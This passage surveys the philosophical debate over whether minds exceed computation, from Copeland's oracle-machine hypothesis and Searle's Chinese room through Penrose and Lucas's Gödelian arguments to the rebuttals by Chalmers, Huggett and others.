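The computer scientist Jon Doyle had drawn attention to oracles eight years before Copeland, in *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind* (1990), a review of Penrose's 1989 book. Penrose had searched the major theories of physics for places where they fail to guarantee computability, and Doyle found Penrose's silence on relative computability "especially disappointing". Prompted by Penrose's ideas, Doyle suggested that someone try to design a physical device for a simple uncomputable task and connect it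 to a digital computer as an oracle. His example was solving Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, such as x² + y² = z². No Turing machine can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. A computer with Doyle's device could, and it would still be a machine, so uncomputable physics would not by itself set minds apart from machines. Penrose discussed oracle machines in his next book, in 1994, and concluded that his argument applied to them as well.

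Doyle also argued that the equations describing a flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit, are probably uncomputable. Yet people build computable digital systems out of flip-flops. Neurons could likewise have uncomputable dynamics that never affect what anyone thinks, so such dynamics alone would not make the brain an oracle machine. The uncomputable process would have to supply the values of a definite function, and the rest of the brain would have to use them.

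### The Church–Turing fallacy

Copeland thinks philosophers missed this possibility because they misread the Church–Turing thesis, which covers only steps that a human clerk could carry out by rote. Searle stated the thesis more broadly in 1992, as the claim that a digital computer can simulate "anything that can be given a precise enough characterization as a set of steps". He argued that it follows "trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations. But an oracle machine's program is also a precise set of steps. If Searle's version were correct, a Turing machine could simulate a machine with a halting oracle and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

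Paul and Patricia Churchland, who opposed Searle in the debate about machine intelligence, made a similar mistake in 1990. They wrote that, by Turing's results, a standard digital computer with the right program and enough memory and time "can compute any rule-governed input-output function" and can display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". Turing's results imply the opposite, because the halting function follows a definite rule and no digital computer can compute all its values.

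Copeland named this error the Church–Turing fallacy. It is the belief that the Church–Turing thesis, or some theorem of Church's or Turing's, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. Johnson-Laird's list rested on the same inference. Piccinini agrees that people have made this error and finds perhaps the earliest case in a 1951 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann. Ord agrees that the mistake is widespread. A Turing machine may still be able to simulate a brain, but that conclusion needs support from physics or neuroscience, such as evidence for the bold physical thesis. It does not follow from the Church–Turing thesis, which is about what human clerks can compute.

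### Functionalism and the Chinese room

Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is defined by how it interacts with inputs, behaviour and other mental states, not by what it is made of. Its defenders often assume that a Turing machine could carry out all the operations involved. In 1981 the philosopher Jerry Fodor went further and made this a constraint on theories in psychology. Copeland objects that the constraint rules out an open empirical possibility in advance.

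If the brain were an oracle machine, Fodor's constraint would be wrong, but Copeland argues that functionalism would be vindicated. Anything with the same program and an oracle for the same function would have the same mental organisation, whatever it was made of. In practice, building a second mind might be far harder than functionalists usually suppose, because perhaps only one kind of physical process could serve as the oracle.

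Searle's best-known argument against functionalism is the Chinese room. A clerk who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a computer program written out as a book of rules. People send in questions in Chinese. The clerk matches the symbols against the rules and sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

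The Chinese room argument requires the clerk to be able to carry out every step of the program by hand. He can do this for any Turing machine program, since Turing designed his machine as a model of a clerk, but he cannot do it for an oracle machine's program. If he could, the genuine Church–Turing thesis would imply that a Turing machine could do everything the oracle machine does, which is a contradiction. The clerk therefore cannot run the program, and his failure to understand Chinese is no evidence about whether a machine that can run it would understand Chinese.

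Searle could put a box on the clerk's desk that answers the oracle queries. The clerk would still understand no Chinese, but he would no longer carry out the whole computation. Critics of the original argument replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the clerk does not. Searle answered by having the clerk memorise the rules and do everything in his head, but no clerk could memorise the oracle. Searle also has a more general premise that formal symbols alone are never enough for meaning. Copeland grants that an oracle machine's program is as formal as any other, but claims that the Chinese room does not support this premise for oracle machines.

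### Whether an oracle explains anything

Saying that the brain contains an oracle may seem to name an ability without explaining it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a version of this worry in 1978. He argued that a good psychological theory breaks the mind into smaller and smaller parts until the smallest need no intelligence. He thought a Turing machine could then do whatever the smallest parts do, and that a theory with more capable parts would contain "undischarged homunculi", little thinkers whose own thinking is left unexplained. A part of the brain that could determine which programs halt seems to be a homunculus of this kind.

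Copeland replies in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that the part could be "brute physical mechanism", no more intelligent than an amplifier in an analogue computer. He adds that Turing specified no mechanism for the basic operations of his 1936 machine either, such as reading a symbol or moving the tape. Gandy told Copeland that when someone asked Turing whether a universal machine could be built, Turing answered dismissively that it would have to be as big as London's Albert Hall. Electronics developed for other purposes later made the machine practical, and Copeland suggests that the same may happen with oracles.

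This reply shows that the idea of an oracle in the brain is coherent, but the two cases are not equal as explanations. In 1936 anyone could watch a clerk read and write symbols, so something physical could clearly perform Turing's basic operations, whereas nobody has seen anything perform an oracle step. Piccinini responds to Dennett's argument in a similar way. He thinks psychologists who credit people with a procedure beyond Turing machines must explain mechanistically how people carry it out. He also sees little reason to believe that neural mechanisms have access to the exotic physical resources that hypercomputer designs rely on.

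Another objection is that oracles make the notion of computing trivial. If any oracle is allowed, every function on the whole numbers can be computed by a machine that has that function as its oracle. Copeland answers that computability is always relative to a set of basic operations, and that establishing what can be computed from which operations takes substantial theorems. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it gives less support to the claim about the brain. If the brain's responses are any fixed function of coded inputs, some oracle machine can reproduce them. The hypothesis therefore excludes something only when its supporters specify the oracle, or at least its degree, and Copeland specifies neither.

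He also answers the argument that a brain with finitely many states is weaker than a Turing machine. He agrees that a Turing machine could imitate such a brain by searching a finite table of its responses, but there might be no way to fill in the table except by consulting the brain itself. In that case, he suggests, it might be best to understand the brain as a device that would compute an uncomputable function if its resources were unlimited, much as we describe a laptop as a Turing machine with too little tape. This meets the earlier demand for an idealisation that could take brains past Turing's limit. It also means that no finite record of a person's answers could confirm the hypothesis by itself, because some Turing machine would fit the same record.

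An oracle might also lie outside the head. Copeland and Sylvan describe a "coupled" Turing machine that receives symbols from its surroundings as it runs. If the symbols are the digits of an uncomputable number and the machine doubles each one as it arrives, no Turing machine working alone can produce the same endless output. Brains also take in information constantly. But the example assumes that the environment provides an uncomputable sequence, and the machine only doubles the digits. Any coupled machine that halts has received finitely many symbols, so an ordinary Turing machine that starts with those symbols on its tape can produce the same output.

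The main argument against the hypothesis is parsimony, since there is no evidence for an oracle inside or outside the brain. Davis writes in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* that there is every reason to believe that executing algorithms is one of the things brains do. He says it "remains unknown" whether they do anything else, although Occam's razor favours the simpler answer that they do not.

### What Turing meant by an oracle

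Copeland's reading of Turing drew more criticism than his philosophy of mind. In a 1999 *Scientific American* article, he and Diane Proudfoot presented machines more powerful than Turing machines as one of Turing's forgotten ideas, and illustrated it with an oracle that works by measuring electric charge. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, called this a travesty in *Machines and Oracles* and insists that Turing proposed nothing of the kind. *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* quotes Davis's equally blunt judgement that Turing introduced oracle machines "simply to solve a specific technical problem" and gave "not the faintest hint" of a machine to be built.

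The textual evidence mostly favours Davis and Hodges. In *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, Hodges (2000) notes that Copeland quoted Turing as declining to go further into the nature of an oracle, but left out the rest of the sentence, in which Turing adds that it cannot be a machine. Hodges compares the oracle machine to the "choice machine" of Turing's 1936 paper, which stops at certain points and waits for a person to decide. Turing called both of them machines although they are only partly mechanical, and kept the term "automatic machine" for the fully mechanical kind. Church, then Turing's doctoral supervisor, reviewed the 1936 paper in 1937. He explained computable sequences as those that a machine of finite size with finite parts can write out, and did not mention stronger machines. Turing left oracles out of his 1948 survey of the kinds of machine.

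Turing's remark that an oracle cannot be a machine is weaker evidence than it looks, because by Hodges's own account "machine" in this part of the 1939 paper means a Turing machine. The remark then means only that no Turing machine can do an oracle's job, which Copeland accepts. Copeland (1998) also agrees that, for Turing's purpose, it did not matter whether anyone could build an oracle machine. The hypothesis about the brain does not depend on Turing having thought of it.

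The thesis is connected with the mind in a different way, through Turing's description of mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. He was interested in how mathematicians see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. In 1955 his colleague Max Newman in effect identified the oracle with this intuition. Hodges thinks Newman went too far, because an oracle can do far more than any human being.

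### Turing's view of the brain

At twenty, Turing drew on quantum physics in thinking that the will might act on atoms in a small part of the brain. His later work suggests that he changed his mind. Hodges dates the change to about 1941, when Turing was breaking German naval codes, and reads the 1950 paper on machine intelligence as arguing that what an intelligent mind does must be computable. On this reading, a machine with a fixed, finite memory would be enough to simulate the brain.

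Copeland finds signs of uncomputability even in Turing's 1950 paper. Turing mentions computers with a "random element", and Copeland points out that no universal Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of such a computer if its store is infinite. Copeland connects these random elements with oracles. Hodges replies in *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose* that Turing never made this connection, and that Turing's examples suggest a computable sequence such as the digits of π would work just as well.

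The strongest evidence that Turing had doubts comes from *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk he gave on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. He argued that a digital computer can do the work of any other calculating machine, so if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. One of his stated assumptions was that the brain's behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation". Turing admitted that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and he mentioned the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum indeterminacy makes prediction impossible even in theory. He did not endorse Eddington's argument, and later said he was inclined to believe that somebody would find a suitable program.

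Hodges credits Copeland, who published the script, with drawing attention to this passage. *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?* (Hodges, 2002) calls it the only sentence in Turing's work that points towards something physical that Turing machines may not capture. Hodges accepts it as a real loophole in Turing's argument, but says it has "nothing whatever to do with oracles", because Turing was worried about whether quantum events can be predicted and did not mention an infinite store of answers. Hodges links the remark to Turing's attempts at a new quantum mechanics shortly before his death in 1954. He thinks Turing was probably trying to make the theory fully predictable, which would have closed the loophole and left the brain computable.

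## The view that the mind exceeds every oracle machine

Penrose rejects the oracle hypothesis along with the ordinary computational one. Like Copeland, he treats the brain as a physical system that may do something uncomputable, but he thinks the argument against Turing machines also rules out oracle machines. That argument starts from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check any proof. A machine can therefore list everything the system proves by checking every possible proof in turn. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statements of arithmetic, including one that expresses the system's own consistency. Penrose writes G(F) for the statement that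 a system F is consistent. G(F) is a never-halts sentence, because it is true exactly when a program that searches F's proofs for a contradiction runs for ever.

An inconsistent system proves everything, including 1 = 2. Anyone who relies on F to find out what is true must therefore believe that F is consistent, and so must accept G(F), which F cannot prove. Gödel, the Oxford philosopher John Lucas and Penrose all built on this step, but they drew different conclusions from it.

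### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel's own conclusion, from a 1951 lecture, was that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or "there exist absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems" (quoted in Lucas 2003, *The Gödelian Argument*). By "absolutely" he meant that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle them. To see why, suppose that some finite machine can prove exactly those statements of arithmetic that the human mind can in principle prove. A formal system then captures everything the machine proves. If human mathematics is consistent, so is this system, but neither the machine nor the mind can prove that it is.

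The theorem does not determine which alternative is true, and both could be. To conclude that the mind is not a machine, Gödel needed a further premise, taken from the mathematician David Hilbert, that the mind can in principle settle every mathematical question. Copeland and colleagues cite a draft letter of 1963 in which Gödel called the mind's superiority the more probable alternative "on philosophical grounds" and hoped to make this evident. He never published a proof. He also thought of the brain as "a computing machine connected with a spirit", so on his view the mind could exceed every machine even if the physics of the brain were computable.

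### Lucas's game against the mechanist

Lucas first presented his argument in 1959 and published it in 1961. He describes it as a scheme for refuting one proposal at a time. A mechanist offers a particular machine as a complete model of Lucas's mind, and Lucas asks whether it is consistent. An inconsistent machine can produce any statement, so Lucas rejects it as a model because minds are selective about what they assert. If the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true but the machine cannot produce it. Lucas can see that the sentence is true, so the machine is not a model of his mind.

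The mechanist can add the missing sentence to the machine, but this makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Adding a routine that generates such sentences has the same result. The contest can continue through infinitely many stages and beyond, and no single program can generate names for all the stages. Lucas is confident that people can keep inventing new names when the old ones run out, though he admits he has no rule for doing so.

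He claims only that, for each machine the mechanist puts forward, he can show that he is not that machine. He does not claim to be better than all computers, since some other machine may well prove the sentence that the given machine cannot prove. He also accepts that engineers might one day make something out of silicon that has a mind of its own.

In 1961 Lucas inferred that "no scientific enquiry can ever exhaust" the human mind. He distinguishes explanations by natural regularities from explanations by reasons, and thinks the actions of rational agents call for the second kind. He therefore sees no need for a new physics of mind, whereas Penrose thinks physics has to change.

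### The halting argument

Penrose came to the subject when he sat in on a course in mathematical logic as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53. Penrose (1996), replying to critics of his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, recalls that his earlier outlook was close to what people now call strong AI. He had worried that Gödel's theorem put some truths beyond human reason. The lectures persuaded him that the theorem showed how to go beyond any system of rules one trusts, and he concluded that human understanding is not computation.

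*Shadows* presents the argument in terms of programs that never halt. Penrose applies it to the methods that mathematicians share, whereas Lucas applied his version to one person.

1. Number all the programs that take a whole number as input, and write C_q(n) for the run of program q on input n.
2. Let A be a program that incorporates all the methods mathematicians have for recognising that a run never halts. Given q and n, A halts only if C_q(n) never halts. A may run for ever on cases it cannot settle. It is "sound" as long as it never halts on a run that does in fact halt.
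3. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is one of the programs in the list, say number k. A(n, n) and C_k(n) are then the same computation for every n.
4. Set n equal to k. Now A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same run. If this run halted, A would have halted on a run that halts, and A would be unsound. So the run never halts.
5. A therefore never reports that C_k(k) runs for ever. But we know that it does, because we know that A is sound.

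Turing assumed that a machine could settle every case and derived a contradiction. A is allowed to leave cases unsettled, so the argument here leads instead to a particular case that we settle and A does not.

For example, A could simply follow the run of any given program and halt if the program ever returns to an earlier configuration, with the same state, tape contents and head position. This is sound, since a program that repeats a configuration loops for ever. C_k(k) then searches its own run for a repeat. If it found one it would halt, but a run that contains a repeat never halts. So C_k(k) never finds a repeat and never halts, and A cannot detect this. We could add this case to A by hand, but the new program would miss another case.

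Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth" (quoted in Goodreads' *Shadows of the Mind Quotes*). The word "knowably" is essential because step 5 works only for someone who knows that A is sound. Mathematicians might be following an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they could never recognise as sound. Gödel had taken the second possibility seriously, and thought that people might even come across such an algorithm by observation. That possibility would also imply that his absolutely unsolvable problems exist.

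Penrose grants that an unrecognisable algorithm is logically possible but finds it very implausible. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, illustrates this with Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero, however large they first become. The standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove the theorem, yet people can understand why it is true. An algorithm that accounted for such understanding would have to go well beyond those axioms. Penrose cannot see how natural selection could have produced one, since abstract mathematics was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks selection favoured a general capacity to understand, which was useful for many other things. To the objection that mathematicians' reasoning may be unsound, he replies that they can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns the standard they use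 to do so.

### "Suppose I am F"

*Shadows* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to see that an algorithm is sound by inspecting it. Penrose considered it the book's central new argument and was surprised that nearly all his critics had overlooked it. In his 1996 restatement, he uses "I am F" as shorthand for the claim that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that humans could in principle use. A mathematician who is shown F can reason as follows.

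1. I don't know whether I am F. But suppose I am. I trust my own methods of proof, so F must be sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the added axiom "I am F". On my supposition the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. A sound system is consistent, so G(F′) is true, and by Gödel's theorem F′ cannot prove it.
4. I have now established that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If F captures all my methods, F can establish this as well.
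5. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can go on to prove G(F′). This contradicts step 3, so I am not F.

In this argument, the soundness of F follows from the supposition that F is the mathematician's own way of reasoning. So an AI researcher who answers the halting argument by saying that the algorithm in our heads is too complicated for us to check needs a different answer to this one.

The philosopher David Chalmers was the only commentator to discuss the argument in detail. His *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) starts from the stronger supposition "I know that I am F" and concludes that we could never discover, even by studying the brain, which formal system we are. Penrose replies that "I am F" is enough, and that his version rules out every system we could write down, whether or not we would ever believe that it describes us. Chalmers thinks the argument's mistake is to assume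 that we know we are sound. Penrose answers by applying "sound" only to F's assertions of never-halts sentences, since a system that asserts the soundness of all its own assertions soon runs into paradox.

F also has to be a system that somebody could write down. *Shadows* therefore discusses robots that learn mathematics through artificial neural networks, simulated evolution and other known methods. The finished programs might be too complicated for anyone to follow, but the robots' designers would know the procedures that produced them. Penrose argues that these procedures are enough, in principle, to construct the formal system that captures what the robots can prove, and that the robots could then apply the argument to themselves.

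### From Turing machines to oracle machines

The five steps of the halting argument also work for programs that can call an oracle. Suppose that mathematicians have a halting oracle in their heads, and let A be a sound program that uses it to recognise runs that never halt. The list in step 1 now contains all the programs that can call the oracle, including A with the same number given as both inputs. As before, there is a run that A misses, and anyone who knows that A is sound can see that this run never halts.

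The statement that A misses is of a harder kind than before. A halting oracle settles every statement that an ordinary program never halts, so A misses none of those. It misses a statement that a program with a halting oracle never halts, and settling all statements of this kind takes an oracle of degree 0″. Penrose makes a related point about a system that gives the correct verdict on every never-halts sentence and asserts nothing else. The system can believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because the diagonal construction yields a statement outside the range of its assertions. Mathematicians therefore need insight into statements one level higher to outdo an oracle machine, and Penrose believes they have it.

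The argument can then be repeated for second-order oracle machines and for every higher finite order. It also applies to a machine whose oracle combines all the finite orders, and to the machines beyond that one. Penrose carries it through order α for every computable ordinal α, and suspects that it goes further still. Ordinals are positions in a count that continues past infinity, and the computable ones are those whose ordering a program can describe.

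In section 7.9 of *Shadows*, Penrose called the outcome "rather alarming". According to the passage quoted on Goodreads, it suggests that we must look for "a non-computable physical theory that reaches beyond every computable level of oracle machines". The alarm is understandable, because nobody can determine whether an arbitrary program halts, which even a first-order oracle machine can do. A theory that put human beings above the whole series would credit them with far more ability than they display.

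On the next page, Penrose suggested a way out: human understanding need not be as powerful as any oracle machine at all, and the physics behind it need only be "not equivalent to any specific oracle machine". Copeland and colleagues take him to mean that the physics of mind might have one of the degrees between 0 and 0′, above Turing machines but below the halting oracle. They point out that this would not help, because the halting argument works for any oracle, including one of intermediate degree, and they regard this as a reduction to absurdity of the whole argument. Penrose did not repeat the suggestion in his later work.

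If Penrose's argument is sound, it supports the claim that mathematicians are not using any oracle machine of computable order that they could know to be sound. He cannot mean that no oracle machine would match a mathematician, because for any fixed pattern of answers, some oracle machine can reproduce it.

### Cautious oracles

Mathematicians often do not answer the questions they are asked, so Penrose tried to make the model more realistic by replacing the ordinary oracle, which always answers, with what he calls a cautious oracle. It accepts statements with any finite number of alternating quantifiers, so the same device can be given Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture and questions far higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. If it responds "true" or "false", it is always right, but it may also report that it cannot answer, or run for ever without responding.

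Such a device is weaker than a halting oracle because it may fail on easy questions, but also stronger because it may succeed on questions that a halting oracle cannot settle. It therefore has no obvious place in the series of oracle machines, and it fits the remark in *Shadows* about something not equivalent to any specific oracle machine.

The diagonal argument still applies to cautious oracles. Suppose A is a sound program that consults a cautious oracle to recognise which programs using that oracle never halt, where a program that waits forever for a response counts as never halting. Given its own number, A must miss a case, just as before. The oracle's caution doesn't prevent this, because the original argument already allowed A to leave questions unanswered. It required only that A's answers be right and that we know they are. In *On Attempting to Model the Mathematical Mind*, Penrose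 (2016) accepts that cautious oracles therefore fail as a model of mathematical insight. He leaves open what physical process might underlie that insight, but thinks the result significantly constrains any candidate.

In 2012 he described what is missing as a never-ending ability to "stand back" and contemplate whatever structure one had considered before. He admitted that it is hard to imagine how a physical theory could incorporate it.

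### Why Penrose looks for new physics

Penrose is a materialist, so unlike Gödel and Lucas, he needs a physical explanation of how the mind could exceed machines. He holds that brains produce consciousness through the same laws that govern everything else, so if mathematicians do something uncomputable, those laws must allow it. He connects this ability with consciousness because he thinks nothing can genuinely understand a proof without being aware of it. On this view, consciousness is more than a by-product of brain activity, because understanding affects what people do and natural selection could favour it.

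He finds nothing noncomputable in classical physics. A computer can simulate systems governed by Newton's laws of motion, Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism and Einstein's theory of gravity. The calculated motions of orbiting pairs of neutron stars, including the effect of energy lost to gravitational waves, agree with observation to very high precision. Chaotic systems are harder because tiny errors grow exponentially, so a weather forecast soon departs from the actual weather, but the simulation still produces weather that the laws permit. Chaos in effect adds randomness, which would not help anyone recognise which programs never halt.

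Penrose offers this as a judgement about where to look and does not claim to have proved that classical physics is computable. He says he is "not fully convinced" that better and better digital approximations always capture a continuous process. He notes that on one reasonable definition of computing with real numbers, the ordinary wave equation has uncomputable solutions. He thinks these questions deserve more work but sets them aside in his own theory.

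Standard quantum mechanics has two rules for how a system changes. Between measurements, the Schrödinger equation governs a superposition, a weighted combination of alternatives such as a particle being in one place and being in another. The equation is deterministic, and a computer can in principle solve it to any required accuracy. On measurement, the superposition jumps at random to one of the alternatives, with probabilities that depend on the weights. This jump does not follow the Schrödinger equation. Most physicists treat the conflict between the two rules as a matter of interpretation, but Penrose believes the theory is inconsistent and that a better one must replace it. He calls this the only big unknown in physical law that could matter for the brain.

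His proposal is that the jump is a real physical event, which happens whether or not anyone makes a measurement. A superposition of two different arrangements of mass is unstable and lasts for roughly

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements. For a water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre, in a superposition of two well-separated places, this comes to about a tenth of a second. For a droplet ten times as wide, it is about a millionth of a second. An electron could remain in a superposition for an immense time, while a cat could not do so for any noticeable time.

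The formula determines roughly when the jump happens. Penrose expects the uncomputability to lie mainly in which alternative results. In standard theory the choice is random, but he supposes that the missing theory fixes it by a rule no Turing machine can follow. In most matter, disturbances from the surroundings would swamp the effect, so physicists would see only the usual randomness. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggests that microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, might protect superpositions in neurons for long enough. The choices would then alter the strengths of many connections between neurons at once. Penrose thinks purely classical coordination across the brain would not be enough, because the uncomputable choice could not then influence what the brain does.

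The physics alone does not imply that the collapse is uncomputable. The physicist Lajos Diósi proposed a similar gravitational collapse in 1989, and Giancarlo Ghirardi, Renata Grassi and Alberto Rimini modified it in 1990. Penrose describes their version as extremely close to his own, except that in theirs the choice is entirely random. He has some reasons from quantum gravity to expect that the true theory is uncomputable, but he calls them "far from conclusive". His main reason for preferring an uncomputable choice to a random one is the Gödelian argument.

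## Whether the Gödelian argument holds

Chalmers thinks that anyone who rejects the Gödelian argument has little reason to believe that physics is uncomputable or that thinking depends on quantum processes. Penrose does not entirely agree, because he sees other grounds for his physics, but he was willing to settle the dispute on the logic. Much of the dispute depends on the premise that mathematicians know their own methods to be sound.

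### Knowing that a procedure is sound

In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to an early version of the argument, which Ernest Nagel and James Newman had put forward in 1956. Given a formal system F, a person can prove that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G(F) is true. But F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, which F cannot prove if it is consistent, the person must know that F is consistent, and Putnam saw no reason to think people could know this about a very complicated system.

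The logician Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example of how hard it can be to know whether a system is consistent. Take the standard axioms of arithmetic, assume they are sound, and add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a particular program never halts, so if it were false, a finite calculation could show this and the system would contradict itself. The system is therefore consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was, and they could not have found out by looking at the axioms. Goldbach's conjecture would work equally well as the added axiom. Someone who could correctly judge the consistency of every system would in effect have a halting oracle, and Koellner points out that an argument cannot start by assuming people have this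 ability, because that would assume the conclusion.

The halting version of the argument has the same weakness. Nick Huggett sets out this version precisely in *A short note on the significance of the Penrose-halting theorem* (*Bulletin of Symbolic Logic*, 2025). The note considers programs that try to determine whether other programs halt when given their own numbers. Such a checker is reliable if every answer it gives is right, even if it sometimes runs for ever without answering. From any checker P we can build a program P* that runs P on its input, loops if P answers "halts", and halts if P answers "never halts". If P* is given its own number, either answer from P would be wrong. The Penrose-halting theorem is that a reliable P therefore never answers, and P* runs for ever.

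Penrose inferred that people can do something that P cannot, since we know that P* never halts. Huggett replies that the comparison is unfair because the person knows that P is reliable, while P receives only a number. A person who started from the number alone would have to work out which program it belongs to and then recognise that program as P* for some reliable P. Huggett proves by contradiction that no machine can do this in every case.

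1. Suppose a program S can determine, for every program, whether it is a reliable checker.
2. Build a program X that takes the number of a program and first tests whether that program has the form P* for some P. This test is routine, because the part that turns P into P* always looks the same. If the program has this form, X recovers P and uses S to find out whether P is reliable. If it is, X answers "never halts". In every other case X runs for ever.
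3. X is itself a reliable checker, because it answers only when the theorem guarantees that the answer is right.
4. Give X the number of X*. This program has the required form and X is reliable, so X answers "never halts".
5. By the theorem, a reliable checker never answers when it is given the number of its own starred program. This is a contradiction, so S does not exist.

It is unsurprising that no machine can recognise every reliable checker. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can sort all programs by what they compute, except in trivial ways, and a checker's reliability depends on what it computes. But the result shows that Penrose has assumed what his argument was supposed to establish, because if people can recognise every reliable checker, as he assumes, then they exceed machines.

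Penrose could answer that mathematicians need only know that their own procedure is sound, and do not have to recognise every reliable checker. Huggett discusses a version of this argument. Suppose that a mathematician's judgements about halting are those of a reliable checker P, and that she knows both P's number and that P is reliable. She can then apply the theorem and conclude that P* never halts on its own number. But P never reaches this conclusion, which contradicts the assumption that her judgements are P's. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false, but the argument does not show which. Her judgements may be P's without her knowing that P is reliable.

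A machine would be in the same position. Huggett imagines a checker with a subroutine that identifies programs of the form C*, tries to establish that C is reliable, and answers "never halts" if it succeeds. Such a checker could be perfectly reliable and use the theorem to settle many cases. But when it is given the number of its own starred program, its attempt to establish its own reliability must run for ever, because otherwise it would give an answer, which the theorem rules out. Penrose therefore needs a reason to think people can establish their own reliability when a machine in their place could not.

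The reason *Shadows* offers is that any algorithm that generates mathematical statements has an equivalent set of axioms and rules, and Penrose finds it implausible that mathematicians rely on rules they would consider dubious if they saw them. Chalmers regards this as one of the least convincing sections of the book. The algorithm might simulate a whole brain, and the equivalent rules could then be about as complicated as the brain. Nobody could tell by examining such a rule whether it was valid, even if all its results were true. Chalmers grants that people can see that their everyday mathematical methods are sound. The difficulty comes when somebody keeps adding Gödel sentences through infinitely many stages and needs ever more complicated names for the stages. Lucas had no rule to offer at this point either.

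This objection does not refute Penrose's carefully worded conclusion that mathematicians are not using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Penrose notes that none of the nine commentators on *Shadows* disputed this, and Chalmers accepts it explicitly. The disagreement is about whether one can go further and conclude that mathematicians are not using an algorithm at all.

### Mistakes and the idealised mathematician

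The argument applies only to sound procedures, and real mathematicians make mistakes. In *Penrose is Wrong* (1995), the computer scientist Drew McDermott cites two famous examples. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody exposed the error for eleven years. Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic used inconsistent axioms. If the procedure in our heads is unsound, Gödel's theorem does not stop it from asserting its own Gödel sentence. Penrose remarks that Turing apparently answered the argument this way too.

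Frege's case also weakens Lucas's answer that an inconsistent machine would assert anything. Frege's axioms implied that 1 = 2, but Frege never asserted it. A program can likewise have contradictory premises and still be selective about what it asserts, as long as it does not draw every conclusion they imply.

Penrose's reply, that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, fits Kempe's case well. The failed proof supplied an important ingredient of the successful one, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976. Penrose's further warning, that all of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were unsound at its root, seems too strong. When Frege's system collapsed, engineers went on calculating as before, because nothing they did depended on the faulty axiom.

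Penrose allows that mathematicians might be entirely computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he asks how computational beings could get anywhere near it. Ord's machine, which runs all programs in rotation, does something similar. It is eventually right about whether each program halts, although no Turing machine can compute the full list of correct verdicts. So a community that gradually corrects its errors need not have any uncomputable ability. The machine has no way to certify that a verdict is final, and Kempe's readers show that mathematicians do not always have one either.

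*Shadows* has a more intricate argument about the errors of its hypothetical robot mathematicians. Only finitely many of the robots' assertions matter for this argument, so Penrose thinks some computational safeguard should weed out the false ones, after which the Gödelian contradiction returns. He says it would take a "conspiracy" for the errors to evade every safeguard, but no conspiracy seems necessary. Any finite list can go into a program, so some program does contain the correct list of errors. The robots would still have to prove that they had the right list, which is again the problem of knowing one's own soundness.

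Human error is enough to block Penrose's argument, but Chalmers prefers to grant that people are fundamentally sound and look for another flaw. If unsoundness were the only flaw, there would be parts of our arithmetical ability that no sound system could reproduce, and we would have to be unsound to see that Gödel sentences are true, which he finds hard to believe.

### Whether a reasoner can trust itself

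In the "I am F" argument, a mathematician infers that F is sound from her trust in her own methods. Chalmers thinks this trust causes the contradiction, whatever the mind may be. He credits the idea to Daryl McCullough, another commentator, and adapts it from a result by the logician Martin Löb. It concerns a reasoner who knows basic arithmetic and meets four conditions.

1. If she can establish a statement, she can establish that she believes it.
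2. She knows that she believes whatever follows from her beliefs by a simple inference.
3. She knows that whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it.
4. She is certain that her beliefs are consistent.

Using Gödel's technique, we can construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". If she believed G, she would believe that she believed it, by the third assumption, and also that she did not, because G is equivalent to that. Her beliefs would then be inconsistent. She can follow this reasoning herself, and since she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe G. This conclusion is equivalent to G, so she has established G. By the first assumption, she can then establish that she believes G, which contradicts her conclusion that she does not.

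No step in deriving the contradiction assumes that the reasoner is a Turing machine, so the same contradiction would arise for an oracle machine or an immaterial soul. Chalmers therefore argues that Penrose rejects the wrong assumption, and that we should instead give up the assumption that we know beyond all doubt that we are sound.

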